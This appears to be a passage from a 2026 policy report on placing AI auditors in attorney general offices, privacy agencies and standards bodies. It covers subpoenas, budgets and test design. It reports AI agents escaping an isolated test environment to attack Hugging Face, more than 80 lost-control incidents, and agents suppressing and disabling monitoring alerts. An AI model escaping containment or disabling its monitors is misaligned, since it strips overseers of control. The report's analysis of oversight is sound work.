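- What do testers learn about a case before they score the results, and who decides what to withhold?
- Does anyone plant cases with known answers, and does the host publish both the error rate and the share of inconclusive results?
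- Has a team with a different employer repeated any of the tests? How far apart were the results?
- How many requests did the team turn down or delay last year because it lacked staff?
- How many days pass between an investigator's request and a usable result, and how often does the developer change the model in that time?

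## Placing auditors in a state attorney general's office

A state attorney general is the state's chief lawyer, and in most states voters elect them. The office defends state agencies in court, prosecutes some crimes and sues companies that break state law. An AI auditor there works for litigators, who choose which companies to investigate and use the results in settlements or trials. Most AI cases brought by attorneys general so far rely on consumer protection laws, which apply to chatbots as they do to other products. Kentucky brought the first state action over an AI chatbot, against Character.AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). By mid-November 2026, at least ten states had sued OpenAI.

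### From complaint to settlement

Like the FTC, a state attorney general's office can issue a civil investigative demand for documents, written answers or testimony before it sues, usually without asking a judge first. California uses an investigative subpoena for the same purpose. According to Troutman Pepper Locke, Florida's attorney general sent a demand in June 2026 to a company that manages prescription benefits, to find out whether it steers patients to its own pharmacies and pays those pharmacies more than independent ones.

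A company can challenge a demand in court, and one that refuses risks contempt only after a judge has ordered it to comply. Demands work better for getting documents than for testing software, so an office that wants to run its own experiments on a company's internal systems will usually need the company's consent or a lawsuit. Filing suit gives the office more options. In California, for example, a party to a civil case can demand to test or sample the other side's electronically stored information.

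Arizona alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents (Levy 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). In a case like this, a technologist would start by opening accounts with teenage birth dates, trying to reproduce the behavior, and saving every reply. In its demand, the office might then ask the company which model served under-18 accounts and what its own tests had found. The technologist would look for gaps in the answers and write questions for the sworn interviews. If the company settles, someone has to turn "stop discouraging teenagers from talking to their parents" into a test that the product can pass or fail.

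State officials describe much the same role. Kirsten Hilton of the Oregon Department of Justice said that an expert can check whether a request is "really technically feasible", according to Bloomberg Government's *Privacy Law Enforcement Enhanced By States' Tech Hiring Push* (2025). A compliance vendor's privacy chief welcomed the hiring of such experts because precise questions are easier to answer than vague ones. Settlement work was less advanced, and Michele Lucan, who runs Connecticut's privacy section, said in 2025 that her office was "getting there on a few cases".

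### Technologists on state payrolls

In June 2025, at least six states were hiring technical experts for privacy enforcement: California, Texas, Oregon, Connecticut, Minnesota and Delaware. Some had set money aside, while others drew on budgets that other lawsuits had already stretched. Bloomberg Government reported that recruits came from the federal government, large technology companies and corporate legal departments. Oregon modeled its approach on the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the FTC, which opened an Office of Technology in 2023.

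The article gives no headcounts, job grades or salaries, so the technologists in its "at least six states" could number six or sixty. Its clearest examples of technical casework, against Honda and the clothing company Todd Snyder, came from CalPrivacy, not from an attorney general. Someone assessing one of these offices should ask how many technologists have permanent contracts, how much of their time goes to investigations, and whether any has ever tested an AI model for a case. Privacy experience carries over only partly to AI auditing. An engineer who can trace where an app sends personal data may never have designed a test of a chatbot, and industry pays far more to people with that experience.

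### California's oversight program

In February 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said he was "beefing up" his office's expertise through an "AI oversight, accountability and regulation program". He gave no staff numbers or budget in the interview, which Reuters carried in *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026).

California's failed Senate Bill 69 gives a rough idea of the cost. It would have required the attorney general to designate an AI team, recruit or train legal and technical staff, work with universities and civil rights groups, and publish a yearly report from 2027. The bill passed the state Senate 35–0 and had no registered opponents, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 69* (2025). The attorney general's department estimated the cost at $3.8 million in the first year and $7 million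 a year after that, for 28 positions and some outside consultants. It also told legislators that it could not carry out the bill without new money, according to the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 69* (2025).

That comes to about $250,000 per position, but the amount includes the consultants, so it is not a salary. The department planned to spread the 28 positions across its civil, criminal, general counsel and operations divisions, so the engineers would have been a much smaller group. Even all 28 would have made up less than half a percent of the 6,093 positions that the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) lists in the department's proposed budget for 2026–27.

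Legislators held the bill in committee on August 29, 2025, according to CalMatters' *SB 69*. Reuters reported in February 2026 that the legislature was considering a bill of this kind, but CARB's *Senate Bill 69 (McNerney, Jerry), Artificial Intelligence Program* now lists SB 69 as dead. CARB, the state's air-quality regulator, followed the bill because it began as a clean-car measure. Without such a law, the program depends on the attorney general's existing powers and money, and a successor with other priorities could close it.

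Other budget requests did better. The California State Assembly's *2026-27 Assembly Democratic Budget Plan* approved a department request tied to the state's AI Transparency Act, which covers labeling of AI-generated content. Eichelberger (2026) reported that in May 2026 the department asked for $4.1 million to hire 16 temporary antitrust staff, at nearly the same cost per position as the AI program. Legislators may find it easier to fund staff for a particular law or a known set of cases than for general expertise.

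By February, the office was already investigating Elon Musk's xAI over sexualized images that the chatbot Grok produced without people's consent, and had sent the company a cease-and-desist letter in January. In September it opened a formal investigation of OpenAI. On September 30, the day the office served OpenAI with a subpoena, Bonta told a business conference that scrutiny of OpenAI and Anthropic was "a top priority" (Cheng 2026, *Rob Bonta*). He sued OpenAI on November 16. Outsiders cannot tell how much of this work the new program did. The complaint lists eight lawyers besides Bonta, but it would not list any technologists who helped, because they do not sign complaints.

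CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) reports that Bonta and a state senator proposed a bill in December to impose "speed limits" on AI development. An attorney general may reasonably campaign for a law, but any developer whose model his staff have tested can now argue that the testers' boss had already made up his mind.

### What the suits against OpenAI have to prove

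California's suit concerns a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. About 700 AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI had meant to confine the agents to an isolated test environment, and says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face.

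The attorneys general knew even less at first. On August 4, several of them sent OpenAI a letter on the letterhead of the Iowa Attorney General's office (2026). The letter cited press reports and quoted a commentator's summary of the missing safeguards. According to California's complaint, OpenAI later acknowledged to the state's investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, though it had publicly disclosed only 27. If that is right, the investigation uncovered a fact that no outside test of ChatGPT could have found.

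The same investigation also showed the limits of a subpoena. California alleges that OpenAI answered with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI said that it had published detailed technical and independent reports, that it would keep working with the office, and that the suit singled it out over a problem every major lab has found (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The state sued 47 days after serving the September subpoena, and the lawsuit gives it access to the stronger tools of civil discovery.

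The California Attorney General's office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes its factual allegations "based on information and belief", meaning that the plaintiff believes them but does not claim to know them first-hand. It also relies on OpenAI's publications. Boone notes that Bonta cited an October company report that agents inside OpenAI could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. A state can therefore start a case like this with very little testing of its own.

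Winning the case will take more technical work. The gap between 80 incidents and 27 may come partly from different definitions. For example, OpenAI might have left out of its public count any agent that escaped its test environment but stayed inside the company's network. Someone with engineering experience will have to go through the records of each incident and apply a single definition to all of them. To show that OpenAI ignored warnings, the state needs the alert logs, the times, and the names of the people who saw the alerts. It also needs the network settings and a security expert who can say what a competent company would have done, to show that OpenAI was careless in setting up the test environment. A good security engineer may be more useful for this work than a specialist in machine learning.

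Eight other states sued separately in their own courts on October 14, and their suits call for different evidence. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable in order to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Lawyers can use a company's website to prove what it promised. For example, the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed in June, cites OpenAI's parental-controls page in its first footnote. Unlike a bereaved family, a state suing over deception usually does not have to prove that the product caused a particular death.

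A state attorney general has to prove that the promise was false. OpenAI has said that "no system can be perfect", so a few terrible transcripts will not prove this, and the states will want failure rates and the company's internal test results. They also have to test the right version of the product. OpenAI introduced a version for teenagers with stronger safeguards in August 2026, so a test run in October is weak evidence of what a teenager saw in the spring.

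States will also need technologists to examine the defense's numbers. OpenAI says that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average. The average would be 14.9 minutes if 99% of them spent 12 minutes and 1% spent five hours. The states' case is about the 1%, so a technologist would ask for the whole distribution. OpenAI also calls its protections for young users "industry-leading". To dispute this, a state would have to run the same tests on rival chatbots, including ones that nobody has complained about.

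### Enforcing the frontier laws

California's frontier law had been in force for more than ten months when Bonta sued OpenAI, but the heading of his complaint cites two older laws, on unfair competition and public nuisance. The unfair competition law bans any "unlawful" business practice, so it can cover breaches of other statutes. He probably chose the older laws because they let a judge order OpenAI to change how it tests models and to give up profits, while the frontier law provides for civil penalties.

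The unfair competition law allows a penalty of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each of the two OpenAI entities in the suit, the total would be $400,000, less than half the maximum for a single violation of the frontier law. Courts can also count violations in other ways, such as one for each customer misled, which could make the total very large. What the technical staff have to count depends on which unit is used.

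The frontier laws could still change the daily work of an attorney general's technologists by giving them a regular supply of documents. Developers covered by California's law must publish a safety framework and reports on each model's risks and intended uses. A technologist can compare these with how the company actually released the model, without waiting for a complaint. In Illinois, where private auditors will check large developers every year from 2028, the attorney general's staff will need to judge whether an auditor examined the right things. The California Attorney General's office said in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it monitors the AI industry's compliance with state law beyond the OpenAI case. This kind of monitoring needs staff who will not be pulled away to work on the next lawsuit.

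### Sharing technologists between states

Few states can afford a large technical team, so it makes sense for them to share one. In April 2025 the attorneys general of California, Colorado, Connecticut, Delaware, Indiana, New Jersey and Oregon formed the Consortium of Privacy Regulators with CalPrivacy. Bloomberg Government reported that under the agreement, members would share resources and staff for coordinated enforcement.

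The members have since worked on the same targets. In September 2025 the attorneys general of California, Colorado and Connecticut joined CalPrivacy in writing to businesses that appeared to ignore a browser signal people use to refuse the sale of their data. Each office could have done this with its own staff. Until a member can name an investigation in which another state's technologist did the testing, it is safer to treat staff sharing as a promise. Test scripts and scoring rules are easier to lend than technologists, because lending a technologist raises questions about who pays, whether confidentiality laws allow a visitor to read what a company handed over, and which state's lawyers prepare the visitor to testify.

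Attorneys general already share legal work on a much larger scale. In June 2026, New York's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena on behalf of 42 states (Harvey, 2026, *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*). One good technical team could in principle draft the questions and read the answers for all 42. But in October eight states went to eight courts, and each may have to present its own expert. If they all rely on the same tests, a mistake in their design could damage every case.

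### The case for and against this host

An attorney general's office can act on what its auditors find. When an auditor notices that a log is missing, a lawyer in the same office can demand it, and can sue if it shows that the company broke a promise. General consumer protection laws also let the office bring cases over products that no legislature foresaw.

State offices are also fairly independent of Washington. In October, eight attorneys general, seven of them Republicans, sued an American AI company while a Republican president was trying to block state AI laws. California's Democratic attorney general sued the same company a month later. Congress could reduce this independence. The House bill that would suspend state frontier AI laws for three years would also give the US attorney general the final say on matters that state attorneys general bring under it, according to Troutman Pepper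 Locke.

A test result from an elected attorney general's office reaches the public as part of that official's record. At least five of the attorneys general who sued on October 14, those of Arizona, Arkansas, Iowa, Kansas and Nebraska, were running for re-election on November 3. Bonta was also on the ballot, but he filed his suit 13 days after the vote. There were legitimate reasons to sue in October, and the dates do not show anyone's motives. The auditors also work for one side of a lawsuit, which creates a risk of bias.

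The more serious weakness is that the office's cases determine what the auditors examine. Offices hear about products that have already hurt someone, and they have good reason to prefer a defendant that can pay. In August 2026 Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety that covered claims by nearly every state, but the safety measures it promised bound only Meta. A frontier model with a dangerous ability that nobody has yet misused produces no complaints or victims. The Hugging Face attack became a state matter only after it had happened.

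Litigators have little reason to publish their methods either. A test plan that becomes public before trial helps the defense prepare, and a settlement can end the case before any expert has to explain the tests in court. If the methods stay unpublished, other states and researchers cannot repeat the work or correct it. SB 69 would have required the California office to report yearly on its activities, but not to describe its tests.

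An attorney general could fix some of this without new legislation. The office could reserve perhaps a fifth of its technologists' time for products that have drawn no complaints, and publish its test scripts once a case has closed. For a team of three, that is three person-days a week, which is enough to try out a new chatbot but far too little to examine a frontier model.

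## Placing auditors in a consumer protection or privacy agency

A consumer protection or privacy agency investigates companies full time, and its staff do not also have to defend a state in court or help an elected official stay in office. It can keep its technical staff in a central team and lend them to the lawyers on each case, which is how the FTC set up its Office of Technology in 2023. Or it can create a separate division that audits companies before anyone has complained about them. CalPrivacy, California's privacy agency, launched such a division in February 2026 alongside an enforcement division that can seek fines.

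### From a lone adviser to a central team

The FTC named its first chief technologist, the computer scientist Edward Felten, in 2010. For the next decade the post gave an outside expert access to the chairman but little staff. The FTC's *Organization Chart* (2020) lists it as vacant. Other technologists worked in the privacy division, a research unit and an antitrust group that handled technology companies. Erie Meyer became the agency's top technologist in June 2021 and left within months for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, according to Digiday's *As the FTC takes aim at tech giants*. Justin Brookman, a former policy director of the research unit, told Digiday that the FTC had struggled for years to recruit technologists.

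In February 2023 the Commission voted 4–0 to create the Office of Technology, FedScoop reported. Stephanie Nguyen, who led it, wanted to expand the agency's technology staff from 10 to around 22, according to Engadget's *The FTC is opening a tech-focused office*. The FTC's founding announcement, *A Century of Technological Evolution at the Federal Trade Commission*, described a centralized team of security engineers, data scientists, AI specialists and interface designers under the chief technologist. The team's first priority was to help with investigations and lawsuits across the agency. It would also advise on policy and keep working with the technologists already in the bureaus.

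Pooling specialists makes sense for an agency of this size. A privacy team may need a machine-learning engineer for two months a year and an antitrust team may need one for three, so neither can justify hiring one alone. Tejas Narechania, a law professor at Berkeley, gave another reason in PopSci's *The FTC is trying to get more tech-savvy*. He said that with its own experts, the FTC would not have to rely on information from the companies it was investigating. The agency also hoped to spend less on consultants, according to a summary of its 2025 budget request in the Future of Life Institute's *Office of Technology*.

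The disadvantage is that case teams compete for the same few technologists. The FTC reviewed more than 360 matters in fiscal 2025 to check that companies were obeying existing orders, according to its *Congressional Budget Justification Fiscal Year 2027*. Divided among 22 technologists, that would be about 16 matters each, before any other work. Most concern ordinary scams and do not need an engineer, but someone has to decide which ones do. If the chief technologist decides, the lawyers may wait for help on an urgent case. If the bureau directors decide, the technologists may never get to work on a problem that no lawyer has noticed.

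### What technologists added to cases

The FTC's list of its technology work from June 2021 to January 2025 rarely separates the technologists' work from the lawyers'. The Twitter case is a partial exception. In 2022 Twitter agreed to pay $150 million after it let advertisers use phone numbers and email addresses that people had supplied to secure their accounts. FTC staff drafted terms that required login security which didn't give the company new data to misuse, such as an authentication app that works without a phone number. A lawyer could have drafted an order that simply forbade the misuse. An inspector can check whether Twitter meets the login requirement by opening an account.

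The facial recognition case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid shows why a case team needs a technologist who knows to ask how many people the cameras scan. The FTC alleged that the chain's system led staff to accuse innocent people of shoplifting, and it banned Rite Aid from using the technology for five years. If a store scans 10,000 visitors a day, one of whom is on its watchlist, and the system wrongly matches one in a thousand innocent visitors, it will produce about ten false alerts for each true one. A vendor could still honestly advertise that the system clears 99.9% of innocent visitors.

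Some remedies are hard to check without engineers. In cases against Amazon's Alexa, the doorbell company Ring and others, the FTC ordered companies to delete models or algorithms built with improperly obtained data. To check compliance, an engineer needs to trace copies and backups and find out whether the company used the old model to train a newer one.

False claims about AI products are the easiest AI cases for a small team. The FTC alleged that Workado advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, while independent testing put the figure at 53%. Testers can detect a gap that large with very little data. Suppose they try 20 texts and doubt the claim if the detector gets 15 or fewer right. A detector that was 98% accurate would fail this test about four times in 100,000, while one that was 53% accurate would fail about 99% of the time. The testers would still have to choose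 the kinds of text the advertisement covers, since a detector may do well on academic essays and badly on everything else.

An agency can also reverse a finished case. In 2024 the FTC charged Rytr, whose AI writing assistant could produce fake customer reviews, and imposed an order on it. In December 2025, under a new chairman, the Commission set the order aside, citing the Trump administration's policy on AI.

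### Studying companies that nobody has accused

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the Commission order companies to file special reports about their business even when it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law. This is the closest the FTC comes to a routine audit. Technologists can help write the questions and spot inconsistent answers, but a company's written description of its own system is weaker evidence than a test of that system.

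In January 2024 the FTC opened a 6(b) study of investments and partnerships between AI developers and large cloud companies, and staff reported on the main contract terms a year later. In July 2024 it sent orders to eight companies about surveillance pricing, the use of personal data such as browsing history to set a different price for each customer. Staff published early findings in January 2025. Other studies are slower. The FTC ordered the companies that manage prescription drug benefits to report in June 2022, published its first findings in July 2024, and described the study as still under way in April 2026. If a study of a particular AI model took that long, people would have stopped using the model by the time the results came out.

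An agency's leaders decide what happens to a study. The FTC lists a dissent by Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner, on the surveillance pricing summaries. He became chairman the same month, and Common Dreams, an advocacy news site, reported that he soon closed FTC requests for public comment. As chairman, he has still used section 6(b), but on a different subject. In September 2025 the Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they test and monitor chatbots that act as companions to children and teenagers.

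### What remains of the Office of Technology

Nguyen's successor, Jake Denton, was appointed chief technology officer in early 2025 (Godoy, Reuters). Around the same time, the FTC dismissed about a dozen employees, including some in the Office of Technology, according to Nextgov/FCW's *FTC removes around a dozen staff* (2025). In May, Ferguson told a House committee that he wanted to shrink the agency to around 1,100 people, about 15% below its January level, because that was what it could afford (Bloomberg Law, *FTC Chair Says He Wants to Reduce Agency Staffing Levels by 15%*, 2025). The FTC's *Congressional Budget Justification Fiscal Year 2026* included the same target and proposed cutting the privacy division from 71 positions to 63.

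Many of the departures came through voluntary buyouts. Marissa Gould, the FTC's acting inspector general, reported in February 2026 that about 250 people left in fiscal 2025, nearly double the usual number. The FTC's staffing history shows a smaller drop, from 1,292 full-time equivalents in fiscal 2024 to 1,225 in fiscal 2025. A full-time equivalent measures work done over the year, so someone who leaves in June still counts for most of it. The agency probably had much closer to 1,100 people by the end of September 2025.

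The FTC's privacy division was cut less than average in the Trump administration's personnel cuts. *FTC's privacy division saw less reduction than average from Trump personnel cuts* (Hughes, 2025) reports, based on a public records request, that the division had lost four of its 48 full-time employees since mid-January. The budget's 71 positions and this count of 48 employees must measure different things, so anyone judging an agency's capacity should ask who is on the payroll rather than rely on a budget line.

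The FTC's Office of Technology appears to remain open. The budget request that Ferguson sent to Congress on April 3, 2026 lists it among the offices that support the bureaus. The FTC's *Organization Chart* (2025), dated December 5, shows it under an acting head, Ian Mason, and the FTC's page for the office still describes its job much as Nguyen did. The *Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission* (2026), given to the Senate on April 15, leaves the office out of its list of four components that carry out the agency's work: the bureaus of consumer protection, competition and economics, and the Office of Policy Planning. But the list also leaves out the Office of the General Counsel, which represents the agency in court, so an office's absence from it does not mean that the office has closed.

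The office exists, but outsiders can't tell how many technologists it has or whether it ever reached 22, because the budget requests for 2026 and 2027 give it no staffing line of its own. The hiring plans are not encouraging. *FY 2025 Report on the FTC's Top Management and Performance Challenges* (Gould, 2026) describes efforts to hire 15 attorneys, 10 paralegals and seven statisticians. The statisticians could help design tests, but the list includes no software or machine-learning engineers. In June, Ferguson told MLex (2026) that he needed a bigger budget for expensive lawsuits and for antitrust economists, lawyers and paralegals.

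The FTC is still buying technical equipment. It won a $14.6 million federal grant for a data analysis system, and its 2026 budget request included $3.2 million for handling large data sets. These systems will help staff search the documents and records that companies hand over, but won't help them work out how to test a chatbot.

### CalPrivacy's inspectors

Voters gave CalPrivacy, legally the California Privacy Protection Agency, its audit power in 2020 through a ballot measure that added section 1798.199.40(f) to the state's Civil Code. The section requires the agency to appoint a chief privacy auditor to check businesses' compliance with the state's privacy law. The agency did not fill the post until 2026, when it appointed Sabrina Ross, a former policy executive at Meta. Her Audits Division employs auditors, research technologists and interns.

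CalPrivacy (2026) compares the division to a health inspector, who checks a restaurant kitchen before a customer ends up in the hospital. The agency points out that most people never complain to a privacy regulator, often because they can't see what a company's systems do with their data. The technologists explain complex systems to the auditors and work out ways to check those systems.

The division has powers that would suit an AI auditor well, including wide discretion over whom to audit. *Audits Update* (Ross, 2026) set out the rules to the agency's board in August. The agency can audit a company to investigate a possible violation, because the company's handling of personal data poses a significant risk, or because the company has broken any privacy law before. Auditors can arrive unannounced. If a company does not cooperate, the agency can issue a subpoena or ask a court for a warrant.

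Ross chose the gig economy, which includes ride-hailing and delivery platforms, for the first audit of a whole sector. California's privacy law covers workers and job applicants as well as customers. The audit concentrates on the right to know because a driver who wants to correct a wrong record first has to find out what the platform holds. Ross wants sector audits to end in public reports on common failings and good practice, which would let companies outside the sample learn from them. An FTC technologist who works on a single case can seldom share such lessons because the investigation is confidential.

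### What the Honda and Todd Snyder cases required

CalPrivacy brought its best-known technical cases before the Audits Division existed. In one of them, Honda agreed in March 2025 to pay a $632,500 fine. Honda required people who wanted to stop it from selling their data to enter their name, address, email and phone number in a form, although it generally needed only two pieces of information to find them in its database. Visitors to its website could accept advertising cookies in one step but needed two to refuse them. The fine included $2,500 for each of the 153 people whose requests Honda had handled wrongly, or $382,500 in total.

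A lawyer with a browser could have found the extra step, but establishing how much information the database needs takes technical knowledge, because a company can always claim that it asks for a phone number to avoid mixing people up. A technologist can test that claim by asking for the structure of the database and trying the match with two fields. Technical staff can also monitor what the browser sends to advertisers after a visitor has refused cookies, which a screenshot does not show.

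Two months later the clothing company Todd Snyder agreed to pay $345,178. For 40 days in late 2023, visitors who tried to opt out saw a cookie banner that vanished before they could use it. The company had relied on an outside vendor's privacy tool without checking that it worked.

An inspector who visited the site on one random day a year would have had an 11% chance of catching that failure (40 days out of 365). Four evenly spaced visits would have raised the chance to about 44%, and a script that ran every week would have found the fault within seven days. A technologist can write the script once and run it on thousands of sites, many of which use the same few vendors' tools. The case for frequent automated checks is at least as strong for AI models, although a chatbot's answer is harder to score than a missing button.

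### Choosing the work and getting frank answers

Lawyers set the priorities at the FTC. A technologist joins a case because a lawyer has decided it may be worth bringing, which keeps technical work tied to possible enforcement. Ross can choose a sector because it is risky, even if no lawyer has a case in mind, so her division could examine an AI product before it hurts anyone. State attorneys general have little reason to do that. But auditors who choose their own subjects may spend a year on a question that no enforcer needs answered, and a division with a new head and a few staff can handle only a few sectors at a time.

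Companies know that anything they tell an FTC technologist may become evidence. It is less clear how a CalPrivacy auditor may use what companies disclose. CalPrivacy presents audits as more cooperative than investigations, but it also calls its audit and enforcement teams a "compliance multiplier", and neither the audit regulation nor Ross's presentation states when an auditor must pass a finding to the enforcement team.

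If the auditors do pass it on, state law lets the agency open an investigation on its own initiative. The agency can also decline to investigate, or give the company time to fix the problem, after weighing whether the company meant to break the law. It must give the company at least 30 days' notice and a summary of the evidence before it considers whether there is probable cause. A contested case then goes to an administrative hearing, and the board can order a fine.

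The size of the fines affects how frank a company will be with an auditor. The law originally capped fines at $2,500 for an ordinary violation and $7,500 for an intentional one, and the agency has since raised both caps for inflation. Suppose a company discovers that it has mishandled 1,000 requests. Under the original caps, if it tells the auditor and the agency fines it at the full ordinary rate, it pays $2.5 million. If it hides the problem and the agency finds out, it might pay the intentional rate, $7.5 million. Leaving aside legal fees and bad publicity, hiding the problem costs less on average when the chance of discovery is below one in three. If the agency promised to halve the fine for problems that companies report themselves, the threshold would drop to one in six.

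A complete firewall, barring the audit team from passing any finding to the enforcement team, would probably do more harm than good. An auditor who found a platform exposing drivers' home addresses could not tell the enforcement team, even if the exposure continued. CalPrivacy could instead publish a rule that refers deliberate concealment, repeat offenses and serious continuing harm to enforcement, and gives companies a deadline for fixing everything else. Without such a rule, careful companies will send lawyers to every meeting and answer auditors as guardedly as they would investigators.

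### Paying for audits with fines

Under the 2020 ballot measure, CalPrivacy receives $10 million a year from California's general fund, adjusted for the cost of living. Its fines go into a separate Consumer Privacy Fund, which the measure meant to cover what the courts, the attorney general and the agency spend on applying the law. The auditors therefore do not keep a share of what their colleagues collect. But the agency's managers know that legislators may find it easier to approve new audit positions if fines are coming in.

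So far the fines are too small to distort much. Honda and Todd Snyder together paid $977,678, less than a tenth of the basic $10 million in funding. A $1.35 million fine against the retailer Tractor Supply in September 2025 brought the three-case total to about $2.3 million. The pressure would grow if fines paid for most of the staff.

The bias toward raising money would probably affect which companies the agency audits before it affected any test result. The agency counts violations by the number of people affected, so an auditor with this bias would pick large companies with simple, countable faults such as a broken opt-out form. An AI model leaking one person's medical history is more serious than a form having an extra field, but the leak might count as a single violation. Someone checking for this bias could compare the companies the agency has audited with the risks it names in its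 plans, and count the audits that ended without a fine.

The FTC's funding avoids this problem. Amazon agreed in 2025 to pay a $1 billion civil penalty over its Prime sign-up practices, and that money goes to the Treasury. If the FTC could keep it, that one penalty would fund the whole agency for more than two years, which would give managers an incentive to seek large penalties. The FTC does depend on fees, mostly from companies seeking merger approval, and it expected fees to cover 71% of its 2027 budget. Its income therefore rises and falls with the number of mergers, which is unrelated to how many AI products need testing. For an audit team, a fixed appropriation over several years would be better than relying on either penalties or fees.

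### How easily a new leader could dissolve the team

The Commission created the Office of Technology by a vote and could abolish it the same way. A chairman can also empty the office without a vote by leaving posts unfilled and assigning the remaining engineers to other work. Such teams can shrink quickly. Feiner's *The technology team at financial regulator CFPB has been gutted* reports that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau lost around 20 technologists in 2025.

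The president now has more influence over such decisions. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the president can dismiss FTC commissioners, as Masnick and Bode recounted on Techdirt. *FTC's Changing Model Raises Questions About Its Mission*, a Law360 article by lawyers at Wiley, says that greater presidential control makes the agency's enforcement more responsive to changes of administration. A technologist who starts a three-year investigation can't be sure that the next chairman will support it.

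An agency can also remove work it has published. TechCrunch's *FTC removes Lina Khan-era posts about AI risks and open source* reported that the agency had taken down posts published under Khan, Ferguson's predecessor, and cited an earlier Wired report of about 300 removals. An audit team that wants its methods to remain available after its leadership changes should also publish them somewhere the agency does not control, such as a university archive.

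CalPrivacy's division has stronger legal protection. The agency's leaders cannot abolish the post of chief privacy auditor, because the Civil Code requires it, and legislators can amend the ballot measure only in ways that further its purpose. The governor appoints two of the agency's five board members, and the attorney general and the leaders of the two legislative houses appoint one each, so no single politician chooses a majority. But the law sets no minimum number of auditors, and the agency left the post empty for more than five years after voters passed the measure without losing any of its powers. A hostile board could keep Ross and give her no staff. To protect an audit team, a law needs to set a budget or a minimum number of audits a year, as well as require the post.

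### From privacy audits to AI models

Much of a privacy auditor's ordinary work applies directly to AI products. An auditor who can trace what an app sends to advertisers can also find out whether a chatbot company passes on its users' conversations, and one who can verify that a company deleted a customer's file knows where to start looking for copies in a training set. From January 1, 2027, CalPrivacy will also enforce rules on automated technology that makes significant decisions about people, such as hiring and lending decisions. Ross plans audits under those rules in 2027, and her auditors will be able to demand records of real applicants, which outside testers of hiring tools usually lack.

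CalPrivacy's technologists have been open about what they don't yet know how to do. In August they asked researchers for ways to test whether a model can infer private facts about people and act on them, and whether it leaks personal information. They wanted to know how to tell a lucky guess about a consumer from a prediction that a business used in a decision.

Showing that a model has inferred a sensitive trait is easier than showing that a company used the inference. Suppose 10% of a shop's customers are pregnant, and auditors suspect that its model can identify them from their purchases. They take 100 customers whom the model has flagged and find that 18 are pregnant. If the model were choosing at random, a result that high would occur about 1% of the time, so the model has probably learned to identify pregnant customers better than chance. To show that the shop used the flag, auditors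 need the logs of its decisions, or a copy of the system in which they can change the flag, keep everything else the same, and see whether the customer gets a different price or advertisement. An agency that can demand access is much better placed to get these than an academic.

Privacy experience helps less with the dangers that frontier laws address. A privacy technologist usually checks whether a system follows a known rule, such as honoring a user's refusal to share data, and can often tell by inspecting network traffic. Someone testing a frontier model has to search for dangerous abilities that may not appear in ordinary use. That takes powerful computers, specialists in biology or computer security, and people experienced in training and prompting large models. A privacy agency could hire one or two such people, but they would have few colleagues able to check their work.

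## Placing auditors in a standards body

People who test frontier models need colleagues who can check their measurements, and a standards body employs many such people. Its staff work out how to measure something and write down the method so that others can repeat it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department, does this for products as varied as clocks and fingerprint software.

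NIST cannot fine anyone, but enforcers rely on its methods. It publishes a handbook of tolerances for scales and fuel pumps, which most states adopt as law and local inspectors apply. An inspector pumps five gallons into a calibrated can, and a pump already in service fails if it is off by more than 6 cubic inches, or about half a percent. A station owner gains little by attacking the method in court, because every other station has to pass the same test. Enforcers have no such handbook for AI, so each attorney general who sues over a chatbot has to devise a test and defend it.

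The US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, grew out of a 2023 executive order from President Biden, and the Commerce Department placed it in NIST. NIST already had experience publicly comparing software whose makers might not welcome it. Its face recognition program accepts algorithms from any developer, runs them on images the developers have never seen, and publishes the results by name. In 2019 NIST reported that many of the 189 algorithms it had examined wrongly matched Asian and Black faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones, and developers kept submitting software after that.

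The AI industry also trusted NIST. In a June 2026 letter, the Office of Senator Budd (2026), a North Carolina Republican, described NIST's experts as "a trusted resource" for AI companies. Companies probably trust NIST partly because it lacks enforcement power, so a developer can show it an unreleased model without expecting a fine from it. OpenAI called for a stronger center that same month, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Praise from a company being tested is weak evidence that the tests are demanding, but it suggests that the company will keep providing models.

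### How the voluntary tests work

CAISI signs a separate agreement with each developer. Anthropic and OpenAI signed in August 2024. The center added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It had also renegotiated the two older agreements to fit the Commerce secretary's directives and President Trump's AI action plan, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

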